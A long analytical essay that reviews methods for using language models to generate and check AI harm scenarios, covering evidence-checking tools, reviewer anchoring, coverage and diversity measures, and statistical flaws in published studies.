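The most serious flaw in LITMUS is that it counts missing evidence as evidence against a risk. The underlying method has a separate "undecided" result for claims that the evidence can't settle, but LITMUS merges it with "contradicting". A search on housing repairs and Polish could easily find nothing, and the verdict would then suggest that the association has no problem. The flaw matters most for new hazards, because nobody has written about them yet. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating such cases as gaps in the evidence. The simplest remedy would be to report "undecided" as a separate result.

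Evidence can also be real but irrelevant. One of the 200 incidents was the closure of Zillow's home-buying business after its model mispredicted house prices. Given the anonymous description and the risk "lack of capability or robustness", LITMUS found papers about accurate house-price models and returned "contradicting". Those papers show that some models can predict prices well, which doesn't establish that Zillow's could.

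The opposite error occurs in one of the paper's example risk cards, for software that analyses data from vehicle fleets. LITMUS gives a probability of 0.98 that exposure to toxic content is a relevant risk. The passage used as evidence is about toxic text in AI training data from public websites and doesn't mention vehicles. It would support the same risk for almost any AI system. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence would still apply to a completely different use.

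The false-alarm rate is uncertain because a language model wrote the no-risk pairs. Some are easy to judge, such as environmental harm from an offline spell-checker, but others are debatable. One pair treats unfair discrimination as irrelevant to a credit system that applies fixed arithmetic to payment records. Yet financial data can reflect discrimination. Sánchez describes an audit of an algorithm that used patients' past health spending to decide who needed extra care. The algorithm overlooked many Black patients because less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Flagging the credit system would therefore be reasonable, but the test would count it as a false alarm.

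Three experts also reviewed 50 results. Their majority view matched LITMUS in 98% of cases on whether the risk scenario fitted the described use, 81% on whether the evidence was relevant, and 86% on whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the evidence as supporting or contradicting. However, pairs of experts agreed only 72% of the time on average, and all three agreed on the labels question in just 22 of 50 cases. The experts could also see LITMUS's labels when judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree.

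### Can a claim about possible harm be true?

Tirupathi and colleagues argue that people should make the final decision because no fact about the world would settle whether a risk is relevant to a use. Two equally well-informed experts can legitimately disagree, since the answer depends partly on which harms they choose to consider. Fact-checking methods, by contrast, deal with claims that are true or false, even if the evidence is incomplete.

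A claim about something that hasn't happened can still be true or false, such as "this cup would break if you dropped it on concrete". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the main forms of technological risk analysis treat probability as an objective frequency or tendency and combine it with an objective measure of the outcome. On that view, "at least one in 100 urgent requests in Polish will wait more than a month" is true or false, and the association could find out which. "Unequal performance is a risk in ranking repairs" is harder to settle, mainly because it leaves out how often, how badly and for whom. Specifying these would remove most of the difficulty.

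Even then, somebody has to judge which outcomes are undesirable, because a risk, in the informal sense common in philosophy, is a situation in which something undesirable may or may not happen (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the user study for *Farsight* (2024), the tool suggested that students who don't use a maths tutoring app may feel left behind. Some participants thought harms to non-users like these were crucial, and others argued against including them. A survey could measure how the students feel, but people would still have to decide whether an assessment of the app should cover those feelings.

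The experts' disagreements about LITMUS support the argument less than they might seem to. The experts agreed least, at 62%, on whether LITMUS had labelled a passage correctly, which is a question about what a text means rather than about values. Difficult passages or unclear instructions could explain the low agreement just as well.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the test. If claims about relevance have no right answer, an F1 of 0.91 can only measure agreement with the incident records and with ChatGPT's version of a harmless use, not how often LITMUS is right. That is probably the best way to read the score anyway.

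It helps reviewers to ask separately whether the harm could happen, how often it would happen, and whether the assessment should cover it. Testers can answer the first question about the Polish message, and the association's records may help with the second. On the third, people may disagree about how much of an asthma attack to attribute to the ranking and how much to the damp flat, even though everyone agrees that the attack is a harm.

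### Asking experts before they see the answer

An early study shows why the checks need people who know the field. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices and classify each under the draft EU AI Act. Two of the researchers classified the uses themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 85% of them. In every error, GPT-4 rated a high-risk use as low-risk, and an outside compliance expert confirmed the errors. The misclassified uses involved vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, and critical infrastructure.

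The overall figure makes this look better than it was. The researchers counted 80 high-risk uses, and GPT-4 seems to have missed about 21 of them (15% of 138), or roughly a quarter. Newer models may do much better, but it is still worth checking whether a model tends to understate or overstate risk.

Constantinides and colleagues then recruited nine people with legal backgrounds and had three of them review each use. This time the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 93% of the uses. The figure may be higher because these reviewers saw GPT-4's classification before saying whether they agreed with it, but the study had no comparison group that judged the same uses without seeing the classification.

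In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did later make that comparison, asking 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save time.

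Experts are less vulnerable to this effect, known as anchoring, but it still affects them. Sánchez reports an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a real system would make, so the drop may not be the same size in a clinic. Training doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

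Asking reviewers to judge first seems to help preserve their independent judgement, which is the reason for consulting them. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled posts themselves before seeing an AI's suggestions, and then changed only about 16% of their labels. About half of their final labels still differed from the AI's. The study had no independent record of the right answers, so some of these differing labels may have been wrong.

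Siddique recommends a similar order for safety engineering. An expert who starts from a machine's list tends to spend most of the time, perhaps 60% to 70%, verifying it and little time looking for what it left out. Siddique's figure is a guess, but the pattern fits the experiments. Workshop participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) also preferred to come up with their own ideas first. One noted that people became less critical of the tool when time was short.

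For the repairs ranker, the coordinator should therefore look at the card and the user, subject and context, and write down what could go wrong, before reading the scenario. The coordinator should then read the scenario with the marks hidden and judge each link before discussing it with anyone. Govers and colleagues had raters score plausibility and probability on separate scales, which is worth copying because an unlikely event can still be plausible.

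Their choice of raters is less suitable for this job. They recruited people in legal or AI engineering work, who also rated ideas about allocating donor kidneys that a transplant doctor might have seen very differently. In the mould scenario, the coordinator can judge whether a request could wait five weeks, but a doctor should judge whether what happens to the boy is plausible.

Including a few scenarios with known faults also helps check whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who accepts a scenario in which the repairs ranker cancels a tenancy, for example, probably isn't reading closely. For this kind of check, Constantinides and colleagues deliberately labelled a prohibited use as low-risk and excluded anyone who failed to correct it.

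Using a language model as the second reviewer doesn't prevent anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models as judges, and seven gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score and related details. If a model does the second review, its prompt should leave out the first reviewer's marks.

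## Measuring the coverage of a scenario set

A set can consist entirely of supported, plausible scenarios and still leave out the one that matters most. Coverage is the share of a stated reference frame, such as a list of risks, that the set reaches. Anyone who reports it has to name the list they used and explain when a scenario counts as reaching an item on it. Readers can't interpret a claim like "these 50 scenarios cover 80% of the risks" without the list of risks.

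### Choosing a reference frame

Suppose the housing association has 50 checked scenarios about its repairs ranker. It could compare them with several kinds of list:

| Reference frame | Where the list comes from | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Field combinations | The team's own lists of users, subjects, contexts and harms | Anything nobody listed, such as support workers who write for tenants |
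| Harm taxonomy | A published catalogue, such as the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository | Thin treatment of a broad type, such as one scenario for all of "unequal performance" |
| Known uses | Research papers, product pages, contracts | Uses that nobody has written about |
| Groups of affected people | The tenant register | People who aren't tenants, such as the neighbour with the shared flue |

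(Recorded incidents and data on real use are further options.)

The same 50 scenarios could cover every type of harm even though all the tenants in them write fluent English. The choice of frame depends on the purpose. An impact assessment under Article 27 has to describe the categories of people affected, so groups of people are the obvious frame. A tester will get more from field combinations. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument about diversity in general. It rejects any universal measure, because people disagree about which differences are meaningful, and recommends measuring the differences that matter to particular stakeholders.

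It also helps to know who wrote the frame. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a hazard analysis by Claude Opus 4.8 using STPA, a method that examines each control action in a system for ways it could be unsafe. Software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of failure, and the model fills it. All 156 slots were linked to a hazard, and all 15 hazards had at least one unsafe action. The paper describes this chain as closed "by construction". The figures show that the analysis skipped nothing on its own lists, but not that 15 was the right number of hazards. In a separate comparison of models from five vendors, thoroughness varied more than threefold, so another model might have produced a very different list and covered it completely too.

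### Counting combinations

A fuller grid for the repairs ranker might have six AI users, eight AI subjects, five contexts and four types of harm, which makes 6 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 960 combinations. Zhao and colleagues request ten scenarios in their prompt, enough to cover about 1% of the grid. A generator could fill all 960 cells, but a person would need 80 hours to read the results at five minutes per scenario.

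Some combinations will make no sense, and the team should remove them before generating scenarios. If the team waits until afterwards, it could too easily delete combinations just because the generator missed them.

Full combinations are a demanding standard, because many failures depend on only two circumstances. In the boiler scenario, these are a tenant who writes very short messages and an office with a long queue. Software testers often count pairs of values for this reason:

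| Pair of fields | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| User and subject | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| User and context | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| User and harm | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Subject and context | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Subject and harm | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Context and harm | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Total | 194 |

Each scenario contains six pairs, one from each row, so ten scenarios cover at most 60 of the 194 pairs (31%), and only if no pair repeats. If five of the ten involve an elderly tenant in a cold snap, the maximum falls to 54. The pair of tenant and cold snap then repeats four times. Because there are only four types of harm, at least two of the five scenarios must also share a type of harm, which repeats its pairs with the tenant and with the cold snap.

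Covering all 194 pairs takes at least 48 scenarios, because there are 48 pairs of user and subject and each scenario contains only one. A carefully chosen set of 48 is also enough. It makes up 5% of the full grid and takes about four hours to read.

A filled cell still shows only that one scenario with those values exists, although the same tenant in the same week could come to harm in several other ways. The cells also count equally, whether they describe 3,000 tenants or three.

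### ExploreGen and the known uses of facial recognition

Herdel and colleagues ran the fullest early test of coverage, with known uses as the frame. They had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition and analysis. They expected it to return mostly the best-known uses without guidance, so they included 46 domains in the prompt, from education to farming. Forty came from the EU AI Act and its amendments, and six from a focus group of eight people in their own research group. GPT-4 returned 138 uses, an average of three per domain.

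For comparison, Herdel and colleagues searched two large computer science libraries and found 97 articles that described 75 different uses. GPT-4's list matched 72 of them, or 96%. It missed a system that gives information about visitors to high-profile buildings, smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people in view, and a tool to help tourists meet people.

The 96% depends heavily on the matching rule. Two of the researchers accepted a match even when one use was much more general than the other. For example, "detect fatigue in individuals" counted as found because GPT-4 had suggested detecting fatigue in drivers. A scenario about driving would give little help to a hospital that wants to monitor surgeons for fatigue. Herdel and colleagues say the result reflects the list's broad scope rather than comprehensive coverage. They consider comprehensive coverage practically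 unattainable because each use can have so many subjects, domains and locations.

GPT-4's training data probably included many of the 97 articles too. If so, the test mostly measured how well the model reproduces published ideas. That ability is useful for a quick survey, but the result is weaker evidence that the model can anticipate new ideas. Herdel and colleagues also compared the 138 uses with the titles and abstracts of 3 million papers, and found no match for 16 of them, such as verifying asylum seekers' identities and identifying illegal loggers. Some papers may discuss these 16 uses only in the main text, and Herdel and colleagues suspect that the news or social media had already mentioned them.

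The uses were mostly realistic. GPT-4 itself labelled eight as unlikely, including one that would track people's carbon footprints by their faces and another that would detect plant diseases. Unlikely uses were especially common in farming and the environment, because facial recognition has few applications there. Twenty-five practitioners (12 developers and 13 compliance experts) reviewed the uses, and the majority view was that all the remaining 130 were realistic, with 91 already in existence and 39 on the way.

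Many of the uses were also unfamiliar. Developers said they rarely came across just over half of them at work, and compliance experts said the same of 48%. For the 16 uses missing from the literature, the figures rose to 60% for developers and 75% for compliance experts. A list that is both realistic and unfamiliar suits brainstorming well. But these ratings can't show which uses are missing, because people could rate only the uses on the list.

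GPT-4 also assigned each use to a legal risk class under the AI Act: 10 prohibited, 66 high-risk, and 62 limited or low-risk. The majority of compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of these labels, but agreement among the experts was only moderate (0.49, with 1 as perfect). They could see GPT-4's label when they judged it, and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have accepted it. For example, GPT-4 labelled finding suspects in video footage high-risk, but two experts wanted to call it prohibited and a third limited or low-risk. An assessor who reports that a set "covers 66 high-risk uses" is therefore relying on labels that another panel might change.

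Herdel and colleagues didn't aim to produce an exhaustive list. They warn that a model's built-in safeguards may keep it from generating risky edge cases, and that its output may give people a false sense of security.

### What a general prompt leaves out

For harms, it is more natural to measure coverage against a taxonomy than against a list of uses. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) uses a taxonomy of the effects of generative AI on news and media. It divides ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being, into 50 specific types of impact. The taxonomy came from scenarios written by a diverse group of people, so it provides a check that doesn't depend on a language model's ideas.

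Barnett and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only the name of a theme and generated ten scenarios for each. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which the scenarios reached every type. For well-being, the counts were:

| Type of impact | Scenarios that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Mental harm | 9 |
| Addiction | 2 |
| Harm to reputation | 2 |
| Physical harm | 0 |

A set of ten scenarios is small enough to omit a type of harm by chance. If each scenario had a 10% chance of mentioning physical harm, a set of ten would omit it 35% of the time. But GPT-4's scenarios concentrated on a couple of types in every theme, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Models have changed considerably since this test in February 2024, and the exact percentages probably wouldn't hold for a current one. Anyone with a taxonomy can repeat the test in an afternoon.

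Measured coverage also depends on how detailed the frame is. Coverage of the ten themes would have been 100%, because each theme had its own prompt. The absence of physical harm is visible only when coverage is measured against the 50 types.

Barnett and colleagues then named each of the 50 types of harm in a separate prompt. They generated three scenarios per type, each with a second version set under a new transparency law, which made 150 pairs. After reading the pairs, they removed 33, which eliminated 11 types. The remaining pairs covered 39 of the 50 types, or 78%. Coverage should be counted from the scenarios that remain after checking, since prompting for a type of harm doesn't guarantee a good scenario about it.

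### Why entropy isn't coverage

A set can also reach every type of harm and still be almost entirely about one. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the scenarios are spread. If pᵢ is the share of scenarios that belong to type i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, H, is zero when every scenario has the same type. With k types, it reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the "effective number" of types, which is easier to interpret. An effective number of four means the set is as varied as one with four equally common types.

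Here are two invented sets of 100 scenarios, compared with a taxonomy of ten harm types:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 25 scenarios in each of four types | 73 in one type, 3 in each of the other nine |
| Coverage | 4 of 10 types | 10 of 10 types |
| Entropy | 2.00 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Effective number of types | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Set A has the higher entropy but misses six types. Entropy is also unaffected by whether the scenarios are correct. If all 100 scenarios in set A had the repairs ranker cancelling tenancies, which it can't do, the score would still be 2.00 bits. Nor is a perfectly even spread always desirable, because an assessor may want more scenarios about the worst harms. (Zhao and colleagues apply entropy to the harms that readers thought of, which is a different use.)

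It's best to report entropy alongside the share of the most common type. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors about time from 15 models. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered over many others. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which on its own would suggest two roughly equal ideas.

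### Estimating what the generator has yet to produce

A team also needs to decide when to stop generating scenarios, and none of these measures can be used for that. It can instead use a statistical method that, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed while working on Enigma and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the types that have appeared exactly once as a guide to those that haven't appeared yet. If a large part of the sample consists of failures seen only once, the generator can probably produce many more that haven't been seen.

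Suppose the association generates 100 scenarios and finds 40 distinct failures. Twenty occur once, ten occur twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 60 scenarios.

The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is the number of failures seen once, divided by the number of scenarios:

20 / 100 = 20%

There is therefore roughly a one in five chance that the next scenario will contain a new failure. The Chao1 estimate, which comes from ecology, gives the total number of distinct failures. It adds a term based on the failures seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂) to the number already seen:

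40 + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 40 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 60

About 20 failures are still missing. They make up a third of the estimated total but only a fifth of future output, because each one is rare. The true number may well be higher, since Chao1 gives a lower bound. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains this in applying Chao1 to music.

This helps in deciding when to stop. If the next scenario has a one in five chance of revealing a new failure, finding one will take about five scenarios, or 25 minutes of reading. The chance falls as the set grows. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related method, the Good-Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new types a further batch will contain. The estimate works well until the sample has doubled, but can become unstable beyond that.

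The estimates require independent scenarios from the same generator with the same settings, so each scenario should come from a separate request that doesn't include earlier outputs. Generating them in a batch would produce too many scenarios that occur only once.

The team also has to decide what counts as the same failure. A missed Polish message about mould and a missed Polish message about a gas leak could be one failure or two. The unseen share is 100% if every small difference counts, because all 100 scenarios are then unique, but it could be close to zero if the team sorts them only by broad type of harm. Two people should sort the scenarios separately and report how often they agreed.

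Even with careful sorting, these figures describe only what the generator would still produce from the same prompt. In Barnett and colleagues' ten scenarios about well-being, for example, no type of impact appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is 0% and Chao1 gives a total of three types. The taxonomy has a fourth, physical harm. Ten scenarios are too few for a reliable estimate, but even a thousand would leave physical harm uncounted if the generator never mentions it.

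Software testing uses the same statistics with better justification. *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. If fuzzing has exposed no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). That bound also applies only to the inputs this tool generates. However, a fuzzer runs the real program, so it measures how the program behaves. A scenario generator does not run the repairs ranker, so a low unseen share is no evidence that the ranker is safe.

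### How similar different models' answers are

A second generator can fill the gaps left by the first only if the two produce different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 responses from each model per request. It measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore not bring real diversity.

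Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and found it weaker than it looks. The original paper used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have little in common. By contrast, any two scenarios about the repairs ranker will mention tenants, messages and a queue, even if they describe different failures. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but we can't tell how unusual it is without a comparison with human writers.

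Removing duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8 would wrongly merge many scenarios that describe different failures. Research cited in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) similarly found that automatic diversity measures capture surface form but reflect differences in meaning poorly.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Parikh also had people's answers for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them.

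This is stronger evidence that models converge, although a scenario leaves far more room for variety than a single word. Most models named ketchup as a condiment, and 91% of the other answers were mustard. Similarly, if a prompt writer forbids elderly tenants who live alone, most models may well switch to the same second character.

The association could run a small version of this test itself by asking several models, 20 times each, to name one kind of person the repairs ranker could harm, and counting the answers. If the same kind of tenant dominates across all the models, adding another model is unlikely to help much, and people will have to list the missing kinds of tenant themselves.

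### Getting more variety

Using a separate prompt for every item in the frame, as Barnett and colleagues did, is the remedy with the most direct evidence for scenarios. However, the frame can then no longer serve as an independent test, because the prompts already name its items. The association could write a prompt for each of the 24 risk types, then measure coverage against the groups in its tenant register.

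Asking for many answers at once seems to work best for finding ideas that aren't on any list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared ways of collecting answers to open-ended questions, and got the most diverse sets by asking for as many valid answers as possible in a single prompt. Good-Turing needs independent requests instead, so a team can run those first, make its estimate, and then use large batches to look for anything new.

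Liu, Xu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with 50 answers per question. Their score, "diversity coverage", adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that 50 distinct answers could achieve. The results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| | Questions with a short fixed list of answers | Open-ended questions from real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 96.9% | 23.8% |
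| Best two models, half the answers each | 97.1% | 25.6% |
| Best model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 97.9% | 33.0% |

The 23.8% score doesn't measure the share of possible answers that the model found, because nobody can list every valid answer to an open-ended question. Weak answers lower the score just as repeated ones do. The comparison between rows is more informative. Splitting the work between two models helped slightly, and choosing the right model for each question helped more. Liu and colleagues trained a selector to make this choice in advance, and it reached 26.3%, so much of the potential gain is hard to get in practice.

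*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another technique, verbalized sampling. The model is prompted to give several answers with a probability for each, and software then draws from that list. These probabilities apply to the model's answers, so a "0.05" next to the boiler scenario doesn't mean that 5% of tenants will be poisoned. The number should be removed before anyone else reads the scenario.

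Changing how a model picks each next word seems less promising. When Jiang and colleagues tried a setting called min-p, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that better training should be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute their reasoning and found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) present training methods, but most people who write scenarios can't retrain the model they use.

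The seven-field format may reduce variety, since *Is Convergence Inevitable?* cites evidence that structured formatting templates cause a loss of diversity. A simple precaution, borrowed from Choong and colleagues' staged pipeline, is to have the generator write each failure as one plain sentence and fill in the fields only after someone has picked which sentences to keep.

### How far human teams agree

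Human analysts also leave things out and disagree with one another. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines a hazard analysis method as repeatable if different analysts reach the same results when they apply it to the same system. Studies in hospitals, which provide a useful baseline, found low agreement.

In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure. The teams mapped the process in much the same way and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

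Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, later compared the teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed even though both were made up of experienced staff.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a service for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and found 72 risks. A matched group spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured form of "what if" brainstorming, and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had a match on the other, even with partial matches included. Some of the difference may come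 from the methods and the time available rather than the people. The two researchers who compared the lists found it difficult to decide which risks matched, and they agreed only moderately at first.

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks from the overlap between the two groups' lists. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. If one group finds about a third of the risks that the other group found, it has probably found about a third of all the risks. The estimate was 190 risks, well above the number on the two lists combined.

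That figure could still be too low. The method assumes that the groups search independently, but both worked from the same map of the service, which included only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it.

Teams also disagree about priorities when they start from the same list. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), two American cancer centres jointly listed 87 possible failures in a radiation treatment and then scored them separately. Only six failures appeared in both centres' top 20. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each centre operates, so some of the disagreement may be justified.

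A team can compare its generator with this baseline by running it twice and having two people match the failures from the two runs. An overlap of 80% would be far higher than the third or so that the two antibiotic teams shared. But a generator that leaves out the same harms every time will also have a high overlap, so this test doesn't show how many harms the scenarios cover.

A more useful check is to compare the generator's list with one that people wrote independently. Suppose repairs staff list 30 failures, the generator lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The combined list has 58 failures, and a simple capture-recapture estimate gives a total of 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. But if the staff and the generator both start from a process map that begins when a message arrives, neither list is likely to include tenants who can't write a message.

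## Using scenarios and stories with people

People who know a service can name harms that no generated list contains. A repairs coordinator, for example, might remember a tenant who always phones because he can't write. Scenarios can prompt such memories, but a vivid one can also keep everyone thinking about that one case. Zhao and colleagues tested whether short stories based on scenarios broaden people's thinking. Their results are encouraging but much less certain than the published statistics suggest.

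### From scenario to story

Zhao and colleagues turn a seven-field scenario into a story in two steps. In the first, a language model simulates the scene. It plays both the AI user and the AI subject, and writes their dialogue, private thoughts and actions in separate formats. It also acts as a "world agent", which determines how the surroundings respond. If a doctor opens a tab in the software, the world agent generates what appears on the screen, and the characters react to it. The scene ends with an epilogue explaining what went wrong.

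The MoodCapture log includes the therapist's thought that a low score makes questions about self-harm unnecessary, and the student's thought that nobody must guess how she feels. The failure is easy to follow because the reader knows both thoughts, while the therapist and the student each know only their own. A simulation of the boiler scenario might similarly include the coordinator's thought that anything urgent would be near the top.

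In the second step, a model condenses the log into a five-sentence story in everyday language. The story has to cover who used the system, how its output affected a decision, what it missed and who suffered.

Both steps add details that the card doesn't support. In one example, the world agent displays a stress score of 7.3 out of 10 and a "cultural flag" warning that the patient may be masking emotion. If MoodCapture had such a flag, the therapist would be warned and the failure in the seed would be less likely. Anyone who has marked the statements in a scenario as stated, inferred or invented therefore needs to do the same for the story.

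### What the judges preferred

As a baseline, GPT-4o wrote a story directly from each scenario, without a simulation. GPT-4o then acted as the judge and compared other versions with this baseline on creativity, coherence, engagement, relevance and "likelihood". These are the average win rates across the five criteria:

| How the model wrote the story | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
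| Directly from the scenario | 50% (the baseline) | 70% | 73% |
| Full simulation | 65% | 89% | 91% |
| Characters, but no tracking of events | 22% | 45% | 73% |
| Events, but no role-playing | 42% | 69% | 85% |

The simulation raised the win rate by 15 to 20 points. Switching from GPT-4o to Llama or Gemma raised it by 20 points or more without simulation, so the 91% is due as much to the choice of model as to the method.

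The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Removing event tracking hurt performance the most. With GPT-4o and Llama, neither half of the simulation on its own did better than writing the story directly. A team using a similar model should therefore either run the whole simulation or write the story directly.

Story length may explain part of Llama's and Gemma's advantage over GPT-4o. The judge's instructions encouraged stories longer than five sentences when the extra length added depth. GPT-4o's baseline stories averaged 122 words, while Llama's simulated stories averaged 179 and Gemma's 159. But length can't explain much of Llama's gain from the simulation, because its direct stories already averaged 175 words.

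Llama's 97% win rate on "likelihood" likewise measures how often a judge preferred its stories, not the probability of harm. Both stories in a pair come from the same scenario, so a story could win every time even if the accident it describes had a one-in-two-million chance of happening.

Two graduate students also compared 100 pairs of stories for each model and method. They preferred the simulated stories in 88% of cases for Llama and 76% for Gemma, and they agreed with each other fairly well (0.62 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o had ranked Gemma slightly ahead of Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models rate Gemma's stories higher for their extra detail, such as irregular heart rhythms and disrupted sleep, while some people find that detail harder to follow. The students' preference is the better guide for a meeting with tenants.

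Even so, readers can prefer a story without understanding it. A direct test of understanding would have them explain what the system did, who acted on its output and who could have prevented the harm.

### Duplicate figures in the appendix

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other language models as judges, to show that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Some of the figures can't be right. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the rows for the two ablations are identical in every cell, although the same ablations gave very different results with GPT-4o. Someone may have copied one set of rows over the other.

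The tables for the other two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, are almost identical. Excluding the averages and the baseline fixed at 50%, 47 of the 55 win rates match to two decimal places, and seven of the other eight differ by exactly 5, 10 or 15 points. Two models judging separately would almost never produce this pattern.

Results from GPT-4o and the two students still support the main finding that simulated stories beat direct ones. GPT-4.1-mini adds some support, since its rows for that comparison aren't duplicates. However, the evidence that both halves of the simulation matter now comes from GPT-4o alone, and there is no reliable evidence that judges from other developers would give similar results.

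Even taken at face value, the duplicated tables put GPT-4o's simulated stories at 44.6% on relevance, below the baseline. The raw judgements would show which figures are genuine.

### The study with 45 people

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether stories help people think of harms. They recruited 45 people, mostly from technical fields, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. After a tutorial on model cards, everyone wrote the ethical considerations for a speculative card, including at least two good uses and two bad ones.

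The control group went straight to this task. The reading group first read one good and one bad story about the same system. The discussion group explored a pair of such stories in an online room, where a simulated moderator and two simulated experts talked about the system and invited comments.

| | Control | Reading | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial slides | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Session length in minutes | 30–45 | 40–50 | 45–55 |
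| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three most common control types | 79.1% | 60.9% | 42.6% |
| Entropy of harm types | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |

Those three types were worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. The entropies correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

The groups named similar numbers of harms, so they differed mainly in the kinds they named. Economic loss came up five times in the discussion group and never in the other two. Benefits followed the same pattern, with entropies of 2.407, 3.242 and 3.868.

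The paper's taxonomy has 21 harm types, and participants together named 17 of them. The abstract's phrase "across all 17 harm types" refers only to those 17, so it doesn't mean that the responses covered the whole taxonomy. The discussion group covered 81% of the full list and the control group 33%, which is still a large difference.

### How far the result can be trusted

The reported significance tests are wrong. The paper gives a t-value of −685.64 for the discussion and control groups. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, so the entropy difference of 1.37 would need a standard error of about 0.002, which is too small to be possible in a study of 45 people.

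Zhao and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data to see how much a result varies. They then seem to have treated thousands of resampled entropies as separate observations. With that approach, running more resamples raises the t-value even though the number of participants stays the same.

The published counts are enough to roughly calculate more sensible values in two ways. The first treats every harm as independent. The second assumes, very cautiously, that all the harms from one person contain no more information than a single harm.

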